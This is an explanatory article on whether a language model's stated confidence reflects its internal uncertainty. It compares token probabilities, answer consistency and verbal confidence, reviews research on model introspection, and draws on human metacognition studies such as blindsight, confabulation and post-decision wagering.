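# Is a language model's stated confidence a faithful report of its internal uncertainty?

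## Stated confidence, token probabilities and repeated answers

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so readers can learn little from an answer's style about how uncertain the model was. Researchers look for that uncertainty in the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it computed while writing the answer, and how consistently it gives the same answer when asked again. These three measures often differ. Researchers still dispute whether stated confidence faithfully reports anything inside the model, and psychologists have debated a similar question about people since the nineteenth century.

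Suppose a model is asked what year Portugal joined the European Economic Community, and it correctly answers "1986". Asked how sure it is, it writes "90%", but the probability it assigns to the text "1986" is 0.55. When a researcher asks the question ten more times, each in a new conversation, the model answers 1986 six times, 1985 (the year of the treaty) three times and 1981 once. These numbers are illustrative, but mismatches of this kind are common. Leading models largely fail to express the uncertainty that other measures show in them, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026).

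### Obtaining the three readings

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. If the model writes 1986 as "19" with probability 0.92 and then "86" with probability 0.60, the answer's probability is about 0.55. *Token-probability confidence* is any score computed from these probabilities.

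Even the token-probability score, the most mechanical of these measures, depends on how the researcher combines the probabilities. Multiplying them lowers the score as answers grow longer, so many researchers average over the tokens instead. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared 80 models in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* and used the geometric mean, which would turn the 0.55 above into 0.74.

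Token probability also depends on wording. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer, though the model has to divide its probability between them. A model could be quite certain of a claim and still assign each phrasing a low probability.

Counting repeated answers avoids part of this problem. *Answer consistency* is how often a model gives answers with the same meaning when asked the same question repeatedly. Repetition is informative only if the program picks tokens partly at random, because a program that always picks the most likely token will normally produce the same text every time. A setting called the sampling temperature controls this randomness. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens with the probabilities the model computed, and lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens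 more strongly. A result such as six matching answers out of ten therefore depends on the temperature used.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. They drew ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and used a second language model to check pairs of answers for entailment. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other, given the question, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as one. They then computed the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread:

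semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c. In the simpler "discrete" version, it is the share of samples in that group. For the Portugal question, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is about 0.90. With ten samples, the entropy can range from 0, when all the answers have the same meaning, to 2.30, when each has a different meaning.

The method can group answers incorrectly. In one of their examples, some answers gave a full date and others only the year, and the method counted the model as uncertain although nothing of substance was in doubt. By design, the measure also misses errors a model makes every time, such as a misconception from its training data.

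At temperature 1, consistency and token probability are closely related. With enough samples, the share of answers reading exactly "1986" approaches the probability of that text, and grouping answers by meaning adds the other phrasings. In the example, chance could easily explain the gap between the token probability of 0.55 and six in ten sampled answers, but the stated confidence of 90% is much higher than both.

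*Stated confidence* is the certainty a model expresses about its own answer, in words or as a number. It can depend on how the researcher asks for it. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer a question and then give their confidence as a whole number between two limits, the lower meaning no confidence and the upper absolute certainty. With the usual limits of 0 and 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 most often gave 95. When Dai and Wang raised the lower limit to 60, the replies stayed bunched near the top of the scale. A scale of 0 to 20 produced somewhat more informative ratings than 0 to 100 in every model they tried. So the "90%" in the example partly reflects a tendency to give round numbers, and a differently worded request might have produced a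 different figure.

Models also express confidence without a number, through phrases like "probably" or "I might be mistaken". Tao and colleagues had a separate model rate how much uncertainty the language of each response conveyed, so the scores depend partly on how that model interprets the wording. Small models sometimes didn't follow the instructions, and the rating model tended to score those replies as very uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, which made the small models look better at flagging their errors than they were.

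### Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Researchers can ask whether a confidence score matches the model's success rate, whether it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, and whether it reflects the model's internal state. Papers often conflate these questions, but a model can do well on one and badly on another.

*Calibration* means that confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so answers given at 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it reported a confidence of 100, a gap of 21 points in the bin that held most of its answers.

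*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of the actual confidence values. The common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model gives three right answers at 95%, 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones at 90% and 60%. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in four, equal confidence in one and lower confidence in one, so the AUROC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A model that uses only a few round numbers will produce many ties.

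Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by their confidence. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) describe a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one. Fleming and Lau (2014) describe the reverse case in *How to measure metacognition*, where a person is right 60% of the time and gives 90% confidence to each correct answer and 80% to each error. She is badly overconfident, but anyone who knew her habits could use her ratings to separate her right answers from her wrong ones without error.

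Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71, within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that they found typical for realistic factual questions. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

Early papers on language models' confidence dealt mostly with calibration. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that their larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the options in multiple-choice questions. This worked when the options had letters and the model saw them all before choosing, so that probability wasn't split between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". For open questions, they had the model propose an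 answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and took the probability of the token "True" as its confidence, which they called P(True). They also trained models to predict from the question alone the probability that they would answer correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". These predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task and were less well calibrated there.

A year later Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, studied models that developers had trained further on human ratings of their replies. Earlier work suggested that this training damages the calibration of token probabilities. Tian and colleagues found that asking the model for a number often gave better-calibrated confidence. On a set of trivia questions, this reduced the calibration error of the model behind ChatGPT from 0.140 to 0.068. Asking for four guesses with a probability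 for each reduced it further, to 0.054.

This result became a standard argument for trusting stated confidence, but the plain request for a number hardly improved the ranking of answers by confidence. A measure of how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are removed went from 0.869 to only 0.879. Also, token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models at the time, so Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with "the model's probability" as estimated from ten sampled answers, which this report calls answer consistency.

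*Faithfulness* is agreement between stated confidence and the model's internal uncertainty, whether or not the answer is correct. Yona and colleagues measure it using answer consistency to represent internal uncertainty. They define intrinsic confidence in an answer as one minus the share of repeated answers that contradict it. Their faithfulness score is one minus the gap between intrinsic confidence and the confidence the response conveys, averaged over the claims in the response. For the Portugal answer, four of ten samples contradict "1986", so intrinsic confidence is 0.6. If "90%" conveys a confidence of 0.9, the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

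A model's stated confidence can be faithful even when its answer is wrong. Suppose a model gave the false answer "1985" ten times out of ten, assigned that text a probability of 0.97 and stated 97% confidence. The stated confidence would mislead the user, but it would accurately report the model's state. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge will fix them.

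A model's stated confidence can also be calibrated without being faithful. Suppose the model is internally confident in half of its answers, which are right 90% of the time, and nearly guessing on the other half, which are right 30% of the time. If it states 60% confidence in every answer, its stated confidence matches its overall accuracy, but every report understates or overstates its internal confidence.

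*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) was the first paper to show a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans noted that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated individual without sharing that individual's beliefs. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each answer to an arithmetic problem with its average success rate on problems of that type, stated as its confidence. They acknowledged that this training could lead GPT-3 to state low confidence in "10 × 10 = 100" because it got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

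Lin and colleagues thought it unlikely that the trained model was misrepresenting its confidence, because it stayed moderately calibrated on kinds of problems it had not been trained on. The evidence for that calibration is mixed. On problems with several correct answers, the model's stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms), compared with 37.4 for token probabilities. On multiplication and division, stated confidence had the larger error, 15.5 compared with 10.4, and did no better than giving the same confidence for every question.

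Any test of faithfulness needs a proxy for the model's internal uncertainty, and the result can depend on which proxy is used. Liang and colleagues describe four points in a model's computation where researchers measure uncertainty: the updates its components make, its internal activations, its token probabilities and the meanings of its answers. In one of their examples, a small model kept giving the same wrong answer to a mathematics question. Its consistency indicated certainty, but its internal activations were close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. If the model had said "I'm sure", the statement would have been faithful to its consistency but not to its activations.

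### Answering a question and judging the answer

Psychologists distinguish these matters using terms from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under noise. For someone in the shower listening for the doorbell, deciding whether it rang is a *type-1 task*, a judgement about the world, and deciding whether that judgement was right is a *type-2 task*, a judgement about her own answer.

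Two things govern how she does on the first task. *Sensitivity* is how well she can tell the bell from the noise of the water. The *criterion* is how bell-like a sound has to be before she says "that was the door". Suppose that on an ordinary day she notices 84% of real rings and imagines a bell on 16% of the occasions when there was none. On a day when she expects a parcel, a fainter sound is enough to make her say yes: she notices 93% of the rings and imagines 31%. Her hearing has not changed. The theory expresses this with a measure called d′:

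d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. On both days d′ is about 2, and only the criterion has changed.

The same distinction applies to confidence. Type-2 sensitivity, also called discrimination, is how much more often she is sure when she is right than when she is wrong. Her type-2 criterion is how much evidence she needs before she calls herself sure, and people differ widely in where they set it. *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, a paper on modelling human confidence, quotes an early researcher's remark that some observers "are nearly always quite or fairly confident", while others seldom are. For a language model, naming the year is the type-1 task and "90%" is a type-2 response. A single "90%" could reflect strong evidence or a low criterion for writing "90%", and we need many answers,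 with a record of which were right, to tell the two apart.

Consciousness researchers faced this problem first because they too have to infer an inner state from reports and behaviour. An experimenter can check whether a flash appeared on the screen but has no independent access to what the volunteer saw. Fleming and Lau trace the use of confidence as an indicator of awareness back to Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow in the 1880s. The reasoning is that someone who feels she is purely guessing is presumably unaware of any information behind her choice. People with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the brain's visual areas, can respond correctly to things they say they do not see, so good performance does not establish awareness. Poor type-2 sensitivity does not show that someone is misreporting her experience either. As Fleming and Lau point out, someone who vividly hallucinates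 a target will be confident and wrong, but her confidence will still be a true report of her experience. Similarly, the model that settled on 1985 could be wrong and still be reporting its internal state accurately.

Researchers with access to a language model's internals can record every number it computes, but they don't agree on which of those numbers its stated confidence should match.

Four views on whether a model's stated confidence is faithful have counterparts in the study of human awareness. On the first view, stated confidence is evidence of the model's internal state unless there is specific reason to think something has distorted it. On the second, what a model does when errors are penalized, such as betting on its answer or declining to give one, reveals more than a number it can state without consequence. On the third, the signal to trust is whichever best separates right answers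 from wrong ones, as measured with tools such as meta-d′, the type-1 sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. On the fourth, there is no single quantity to report. A stated confidence of 90%, a token probability of 0.55 and the same answer in six out of ten repeated attempts measure different things, and their disagreement does not show that any of them is false.

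## The case for taking the report as evidence

The most direct way to find out whether a volunteer saw a flash on a screen is to ask her. Brain scans and reaction times can also indicate what someone experienced, but researchers learned to interpret those signs by comparing them with what people said. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024), a review of ways to measure awareness, describes the usual method. An experimenter shows a picture so faintly or briefly that people see it only about half the time, then compares their brain activity when they report seeing it with their brain activity when they report seeing nothing. The picture is the same each time, so only the reports separate the two sets of trials, and the brain measure would be worthless if the reports were.

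Many researchers prefer to test performance, for example by having people choose which of two shapes appeared. This avoids relying on reports like "I saw it", which people use to mean different things. But it assumes that anyone who responds correctly to something is aware of it. Blindsight is a counterexample, and researchers could recognise it only because patients said they couldn't see the things they responded to correctly.

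Only part of this argument applies to language models. Researchers can compute a model's token probabilities without asking it anything, so they didn't need its reports to establish what those numbers mean. The argument does support the more modest claim that a report is evidence about whatever produced it. Researchers who ignore a report therefore lose information, unless something has distorted the report.

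### The guessing and zero-correlation criteria

Reports are useful even when they disagree with performance, because the disagreement can reveal knowledge that someone is unaware of having. In experiments in the 1880s, Peirce and Jastrow felt two slightly different pressures on a finger. Each time, they had to choose the stronger one and rate from 0 to 3 how clearly it seemed stronger. Even when they rated it 0, meaning no preference, they chose correctly well over half the time.

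Psychologists now call this the *guessing criterion*: a person has unconscious knowledge if she does better than chance on answers she calls guesses. Suppose she compares pairs of weights and gets 62 right out of 100 answers she calls guesses. Someone answering by coin toss would do at least that well only about 1% of the time, so she probably knows something about the weights without being aware of it.

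The *zero-correlation criterion* compares confidence with accuracy across all of a person's answers. Suppose someone comparing pairs of weights is right on 65 of 100 pairs when she says "sure" and on 65 of 100 when she says "guess". She can tell the weights apart to some extent, but her confidence doesn't indicate when she is doing so. If the figures were 80 and 50, she would be aware of at least some of what she knew. A language model would meet this criterion if its confidence had an AUROC of 0.5.

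Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, found both conscious and unconscious knowledge in the same group of people. Thirty students memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. For each string they said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree, having been told that guessing meant doing no better than a coin flip. They were right more than half the time even when they said they were guessing, and about 15 percentage points more accurate when they said they were sure.

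In 1960 the psychologist Charles Eriksen objected that such reports might show only where each person sets her criterion, since a cautious student might say "guess" even when she has a faint idea of the answer. Dienes and Seth tested this with another thirty students, who could win a sweet on each trial, with nothing to lose, by relying either on their answer or on a card drawn from a shuffled pair, one of which carried the prize. A student who thought her answer even slightly more likely than not to be right had reason to rely on it. When students chose the card, 58% of their answers were still right, so caution cannot explain the whole effect. It probably explains some of it, because these students chose the card on only 28% of trials, while those who gave ratings said "guess" on 46%.

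Suppose a language model says it is guessing on four-option questions but gets 60% right, when chance would give 25%. From its reports and score alone, we can't tell whether it has information that its reports don't reflect or whether its training gave it a high threshold for expressing confidence.

### Rating the answer and rating the experience

Confidence ratings are only one kind of report. Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard developed another, the Perceptual Awareness Scale, by showing people coloured shapes very briefly and letting them create their own categories for how clear the experience was. The scale has four steps: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear image and an absolutely clear image. People use it to rate their experience rather than their confidence in an answer. The two ratings can differ, since a person might definitely glimpse something and still doubt which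 shape it was, or see nothing and trust a hunch.

In 2010, Kristian Sandberg and colleagues compared the two scales, along with bets, by asking people to identify shapes shown briefly. Clarity ratings followed accuracy more closely than confidence ratings did, especially when the shapes were hard to see. This suggests that confidence ratings can miss faint experiences. But on every scale, people did better than chance when they chose the lowest rating, so even the best of these reports missed some of what people knew.

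A model's stated confidence corresponds to the confidence rating because both are judgements about an answer. A clarity rating would have no obvious equivalent unless the model had experiences to rate.

### How people misreport themselves

The best-known evidence against self-reports concerns the causes of behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

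In a more striking example from 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call the failure to notice the swap *choice blindness* and the sincere invention of such explanations *confabulation*.

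K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that the accuracy of a report depends on what it is about. They argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to at the time, such as the steps of a sum they are doing aloud. When asked about something they never attended to, such as the effect of a stocking's position, they have to infer the answer. A question about confidence, put immediately after the answer, concerns a present state and so avoids much of the problem that Nisbett and Wilson found.

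The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2008 that people are often wrong even about their current experience. Many believe, for instance, that they see a wide area in sharp detail, and are surprised to find that they cannot identify a playing card held slightly to one side of where they are looking. A person who can be wrong about what her vision is like at that moment could also be wrong about how sure she is, so the reply by Ericsson and Simon makes confidence reports more credible but not infallible.

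### Self-report or imitation

A further difficulty is that language models learn from text in which people describe their own thoughts and doubts. A model could write "I'm fairly sure, but please check" because people often write such things after similar answers. To tell self-report from imitation, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a model's statement is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the statement.

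Comșa and Shanahan tried two cases on Google's Gemini models. In the first, the model wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. It had no way to do that, and they concluded that it was imitating human writers. In the second, they asked the model to write a sentence about elephants and judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, the model wrote a plain fact and answered "low". At a high one, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains and answered "high". They counted this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer.

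They suggest that a model could assess its uncertainty in much the same way, by writing several answers out of the user's sight, checking how well the answers agree and reporting the result.

Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that this definition is too broad. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly say that she has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but she has not introspected. In their view, introspection must give a system more reliable information about its internal state than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

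They then repeated the temperature experiment with four models from OpenAI and Google. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting, and those told to write a factual one nearly always reported a low temperature. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. These results are limited evidence about stated confidence, because the program applies the temperature setting after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model has no direct access to the setting. A model could be unable to report its temperature and still be able to report a state that it does compute.

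A model's report of its confidence can be faithful without privileged access. If a model counted how many of its answers to a question matched and reported 60%, the figure would be faithful to its answer consistency, even though an outsider could have made the same count. Privileged access would make the report more useful, because there is little reason to rely on the model for information an outsider can get just as easily.

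### Testing for privileged access

*Privileged access* is a way of knowing one's own states that other people lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can recognise without observing her own behaviour. To test for privileged access in language models, researchers have one model predict something about itself and a second model predict the same thing about the first, using the same evidence. If the first model has information that the evidence leaves out, its predictions should be more accurate.

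Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found in *Looking Inward* that the models they tested predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. They trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character would be, and trained other models on the same facts about those replies. On new tasks, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap.

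A further experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour through additional training that included no questions about the model. The model's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so it was not simply repeating memorised facts about itself.

The ability did not extend to features of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story the model would write. Models also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" would change their answer. Llama got 74.5% of these predictions about itself right, and GPT-4o got 76.5% right about Llama.

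Binder and colleagues explain that, applied to confidence, the test would require a model to outperform a second model, trained on the same record of the first model's successes, at predicting which questions the first model will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues had tried a version of this with earlier models, with mixed but generally positive results.

A model might also predict itself well just because no other model resembles it so closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing 21 models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how much more probability it gave to one than to the other. They also asked it which sentence was better. The correlation between a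 model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was no higher than the similarity between models would predict.

This result is closely relevant to stated confidence because it comes from comparing a model's answers about text with the probabilities the model assigns to that text. But these models were not trained to predict themselves, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical is different from judging whether one's own answer is right.

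Tests from 2026 have not settled the matter. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training two small models to predict their own behaviour. Each predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that when researchers train a model to interpret another model's activations, they usually get better results by starting from a copy of the model under study.

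Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, came closer to the question of confidence, though they studied models' activations rather than their statements. They trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from its activations as it read the question. Probes using a different model's activations generally did about as well, but the models tended to succeed on the same questions, so one model's activations could help predict another's success. On factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes using the model's own activations did slightly better, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on one set of trivia questions. They had no such advantage in mathematics. Models may therefore have some private information about which facts they know, but a probe's success does not show that their stated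 confidence uses it.

### Changing the state to see whether the report follows

A more direct way to test the causal condition is to alter a model's internal state and see whether its report changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025), Lindsey did this with Anthropic's Claude models. To represent "all caps", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a comparison text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

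In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept. When a concept was injected at the best layer and strength, the model detected and named it about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the model may have invented the rest of its descriptions.

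Lindsey counts a model's report of an internal state as introspection only if the report is accurate and the state caused it. The causal link must run inside the model, not through text it has already written and can read. The model must also represent the state as one of its own, as in "I am having a thought about shouting", before reporting it. The experiments provide only indirect evidence that the model meets this last requirement.

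Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose a simpler explanation of such results, that the models detect only that something is unusual. They added trials that left the model's activations alone but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of results, but often classified these new trials as injected thoughts too. They could not reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart even when "the prompt was manipulated" was an available answer. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly found that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

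A model that can locate a disturbance in its activations does not necessarily have general access to its internal states, because the task may be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked it which one. Their 32-billion-parameter model chose correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance, but its accuracy fell to 37.7% when they introduced the disturbance at a later layer. A probe could find the sentence 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights, so the disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to read.

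A model can also report an internal state accurately without basing the report on that state. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report internal values, such as the activity of a single neuron, through an added numerical output. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers replaced the real value with a different one, many reports did not match the new value. This happened because the models had learned to infer the value from other signals that usually accompany it. Training the models on replaced values largely fixed the problem.

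Stated confidence could go wrong in the same way. If a model is usually unsure about obscure people, it could learn to state low confidence whenever a question names one, without drawing on its uncertainty about that question. Singh and colleagues found that names alone can be informative. In an earlier study, a model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its remembered facts would compete with a contradictory text. For the true answer, the model was right 46% of the time, while a classifier that saw only two names from the question was right 50% of the time. To rule out this shortcut for confidence, researchers have to alter the model's uncertainty and check whether its stated confidence changes to match.

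### What a faithful report would show about experience

If a model's stated confidence followed its internal uncertainty in such experiments, the report would be good evidence of that uncertainty, but it would not show that being uncertain feels like anything to the model. Comșa and Shanahan distinguish the processing that leads to a self-report from the felt quality of the state it describes, and they apply introspection to language models only as a kind of processing. Lindsey likewise makes no claim about subjective experience.

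We can learn what a person is experiencing from her report because we already have good reason to think that she has experiences. Whether a language model has any is still an open question, and the output "I'm 60% sure" does not help to answer it. A weather program that prints an accurate margin of error also reports its own uncertainty, but few people would take that as a sign of experience.

How strongly a faithful report would count as evidence of consciousness depends partly on the theory of consciousness. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the person represents herself as being in it. On these theories, a model that represented its own uncertainty would have something essential to consciousness. But accurate reports would not establish that a model represented its own uncertainty. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could print "my activations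 were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. The rule would often be correct without representing anything about itself.

Other theorists separate *phenomenal consciousness*, what an experience is like, from *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning, action and speech. A faithful confidence report would be evidence that the model can draw on information about its uncertainty when it reports, which is at most a limited form of access. An unfaithful report would not rule out experience either. Infants cannot put a number on their confidence, and adults can be wrong about what they see, but neither fact suggests that they experience nothing.

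## The case for watching what is wagered

Someone who has to bet money on her answer has more reason to consider how likely it is to be right than someone who only has to say "I'm sure." In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed measuring awareness with bets. In their method, *post-decision wagering*, a person answers a question, such as whether a pattern appeared on a screen, and then bets a small or large sum on her answer. She wins the sum if she is right and loses it if she is wrong. If she answers well but bets no more when she is right than when she is wrong, the researchers conclude that she is unaware of knowing the answers.

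Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, argues that people often have no motive to report their confidence precisely, and that money provides one. Bets also avoid words like "aware" and "confident", which people interpret differently. Persaud cites a patient with amnesia whom Édouard Claparède described in 1911. Claparède had pricked her with a pin hidden in his hand, and afterwards she pulled her hand away whenever she saw him, though she denied remembering the pin. When he kept asking why, she finally said that someone might have a pin in his hand. How much she seemed to know depended on how he questioned her. The language models that gave different confidence ratings on different scales pose a similar problem.

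### Good answers and poor bets

Persaud and colleagues tested the method on GY, a man with blindsight who could not see on his right side because of a brain injury. Dobbs, Koch and Preuschoff report in *Betting on Consciousness* that he correctly judged whether a faint pattern was present 70% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After each answer he could bet £1 or 50p, according to Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is*. He chose the larger bet after only 48% of his correct answers. Always betting £1 would have won him an average of 40p per answer, twice as much as always betting 50p. He did bet high when he consciously saw a pattern.

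Healthy volunteers did something similar with strings of letters that followed hidden rules, the kind of task Dienes and Seth later used. They classified 81% of new strings correctly, but made the larger bet after only 45% of their correct answers and 32% of their wrong ones. With bets of £1 and £2, that pattern averages about 92p per answer, while always betting £2 would have earned £1.24.

Other volunteers played the Iowa gambling task, in which people win or lose money by drawing cards from four decks. Two decks make a profit overall and two make a loss, but players have to discover which are which. They bet on each card before turning it over. Most learned to favour the profitable decks, but they usually drew at least 30 cards from those decks before they started betting heavily. This delay disappeared when the researchers asked players every ten cards what they knew about the game.

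Persaud and colleagues concluded that asking players about their awareness can change it, which would be a reason to use bets instead. The questions might also have made players confident enough to risk more money. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* describes a later test of whether caution explains the delay. The researchers measured each player's risk aversion and used it to predict the bets. Risk aversion explained only part of the gap between choosing well and betting well.

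The method seems attractive because it does not require introspection. Persaud told Scientific American (*Consciousness May Be a Sure Bet*) that a confidence rating tests whether people are aware of their own awareness, whereas a bet measures awareness directly. But to bet sensibly, a person has to judge how likely her answer is to be right, as she does when she rates her confidence.

The results for the letter strings also suggest that the volunteers were partly aware of what they knew. The percentages above imply that they were right about 86% of the time when they bet high and 78% when they bet low. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) criticises the original analysis of these results for using a statistical test that did not allow for bets and accuracy being only partly independent.

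### Why someone might bet low on an answer she trusts

Suppose a person can bet £1 or £2 at even odds, and her chance of being right is p. On average, the £2 bet wins 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2 pounds. The £1 bet wins half as much, 2p − 1. The larger bet is therefore better whenever p is above 0.5, so even someone who is 51% sure should bet £2.

However, most people dislike losing a sum of money more than they like winning it, a tendency called *loss aversion*. If a loss weighs k times as much as a gain of the same size, a bet of B pounds is worth

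pB − k(1 − p)B = B[p − k(1 − p)]

When the part in square brackets is positive, a larger bet is better. When it is negative, a smaller one is. It is positive when

p > k/(1 + k)

For someone who weighs gains and losses equally, k is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, k is 2 and the threshold is two-thirds, so a person who knows she is 60% sure bets low. An experimenter would be wrong to infer from her low bet that she was unaware of knowing the answer, because the bet depends on how sure she must be to risk the larger sum as well as on how sure she is.

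Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher raised this objection in 2008. A person who believes she is purely guessing has no financial reason to prefer the small bet, because at even odds both bets win nothing on average. Schurger and Sher suggested that people who are guessing bet low because they are loss averse. If so, the method relies on loss aversion to reveal guessing, but loss aversion can also make people bet low when they have some confidence.

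Dienes and Seth found that bets do depend on attitudes to risk. They had 40 students bet one or two sweets on each answer about the letter strings, while another group rated their confidence in words. To measure risk aversion, they asked students how much they would pay for one of ten tickets in a lottery with a £10 prize, and then with a £100 prize. Among the 30 bettors who answered, the more risk-averse students appeared to have less conscious knowledge, as measured by their bets (a correlation of 0.52). There was no reliable correlation among students who gave verbal ratings. The bettors also bet low on 63% of trials, more often than the verbal group said "guess".

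People don't always bet to win as much as possible. In a 2005 experiment that Dienes and Seth discuss, participants could bet one, two or three tokens. They were right more often when they bet two tokens than when they bet one, so they had some idea of when they were right. But anyone with any confidence at all would have won most, on average, by betting three. The participants may have been using the number of tokens as a confidence scale.

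Encouraging larger bets doesn't remove the problem. In *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, researchers told volunteers that betting high all the time was fine and that they should try it even on "a vague hunch". This probably lowers the confidence threshold for betting high, but the experimenter still doesn't know where that threshold is.

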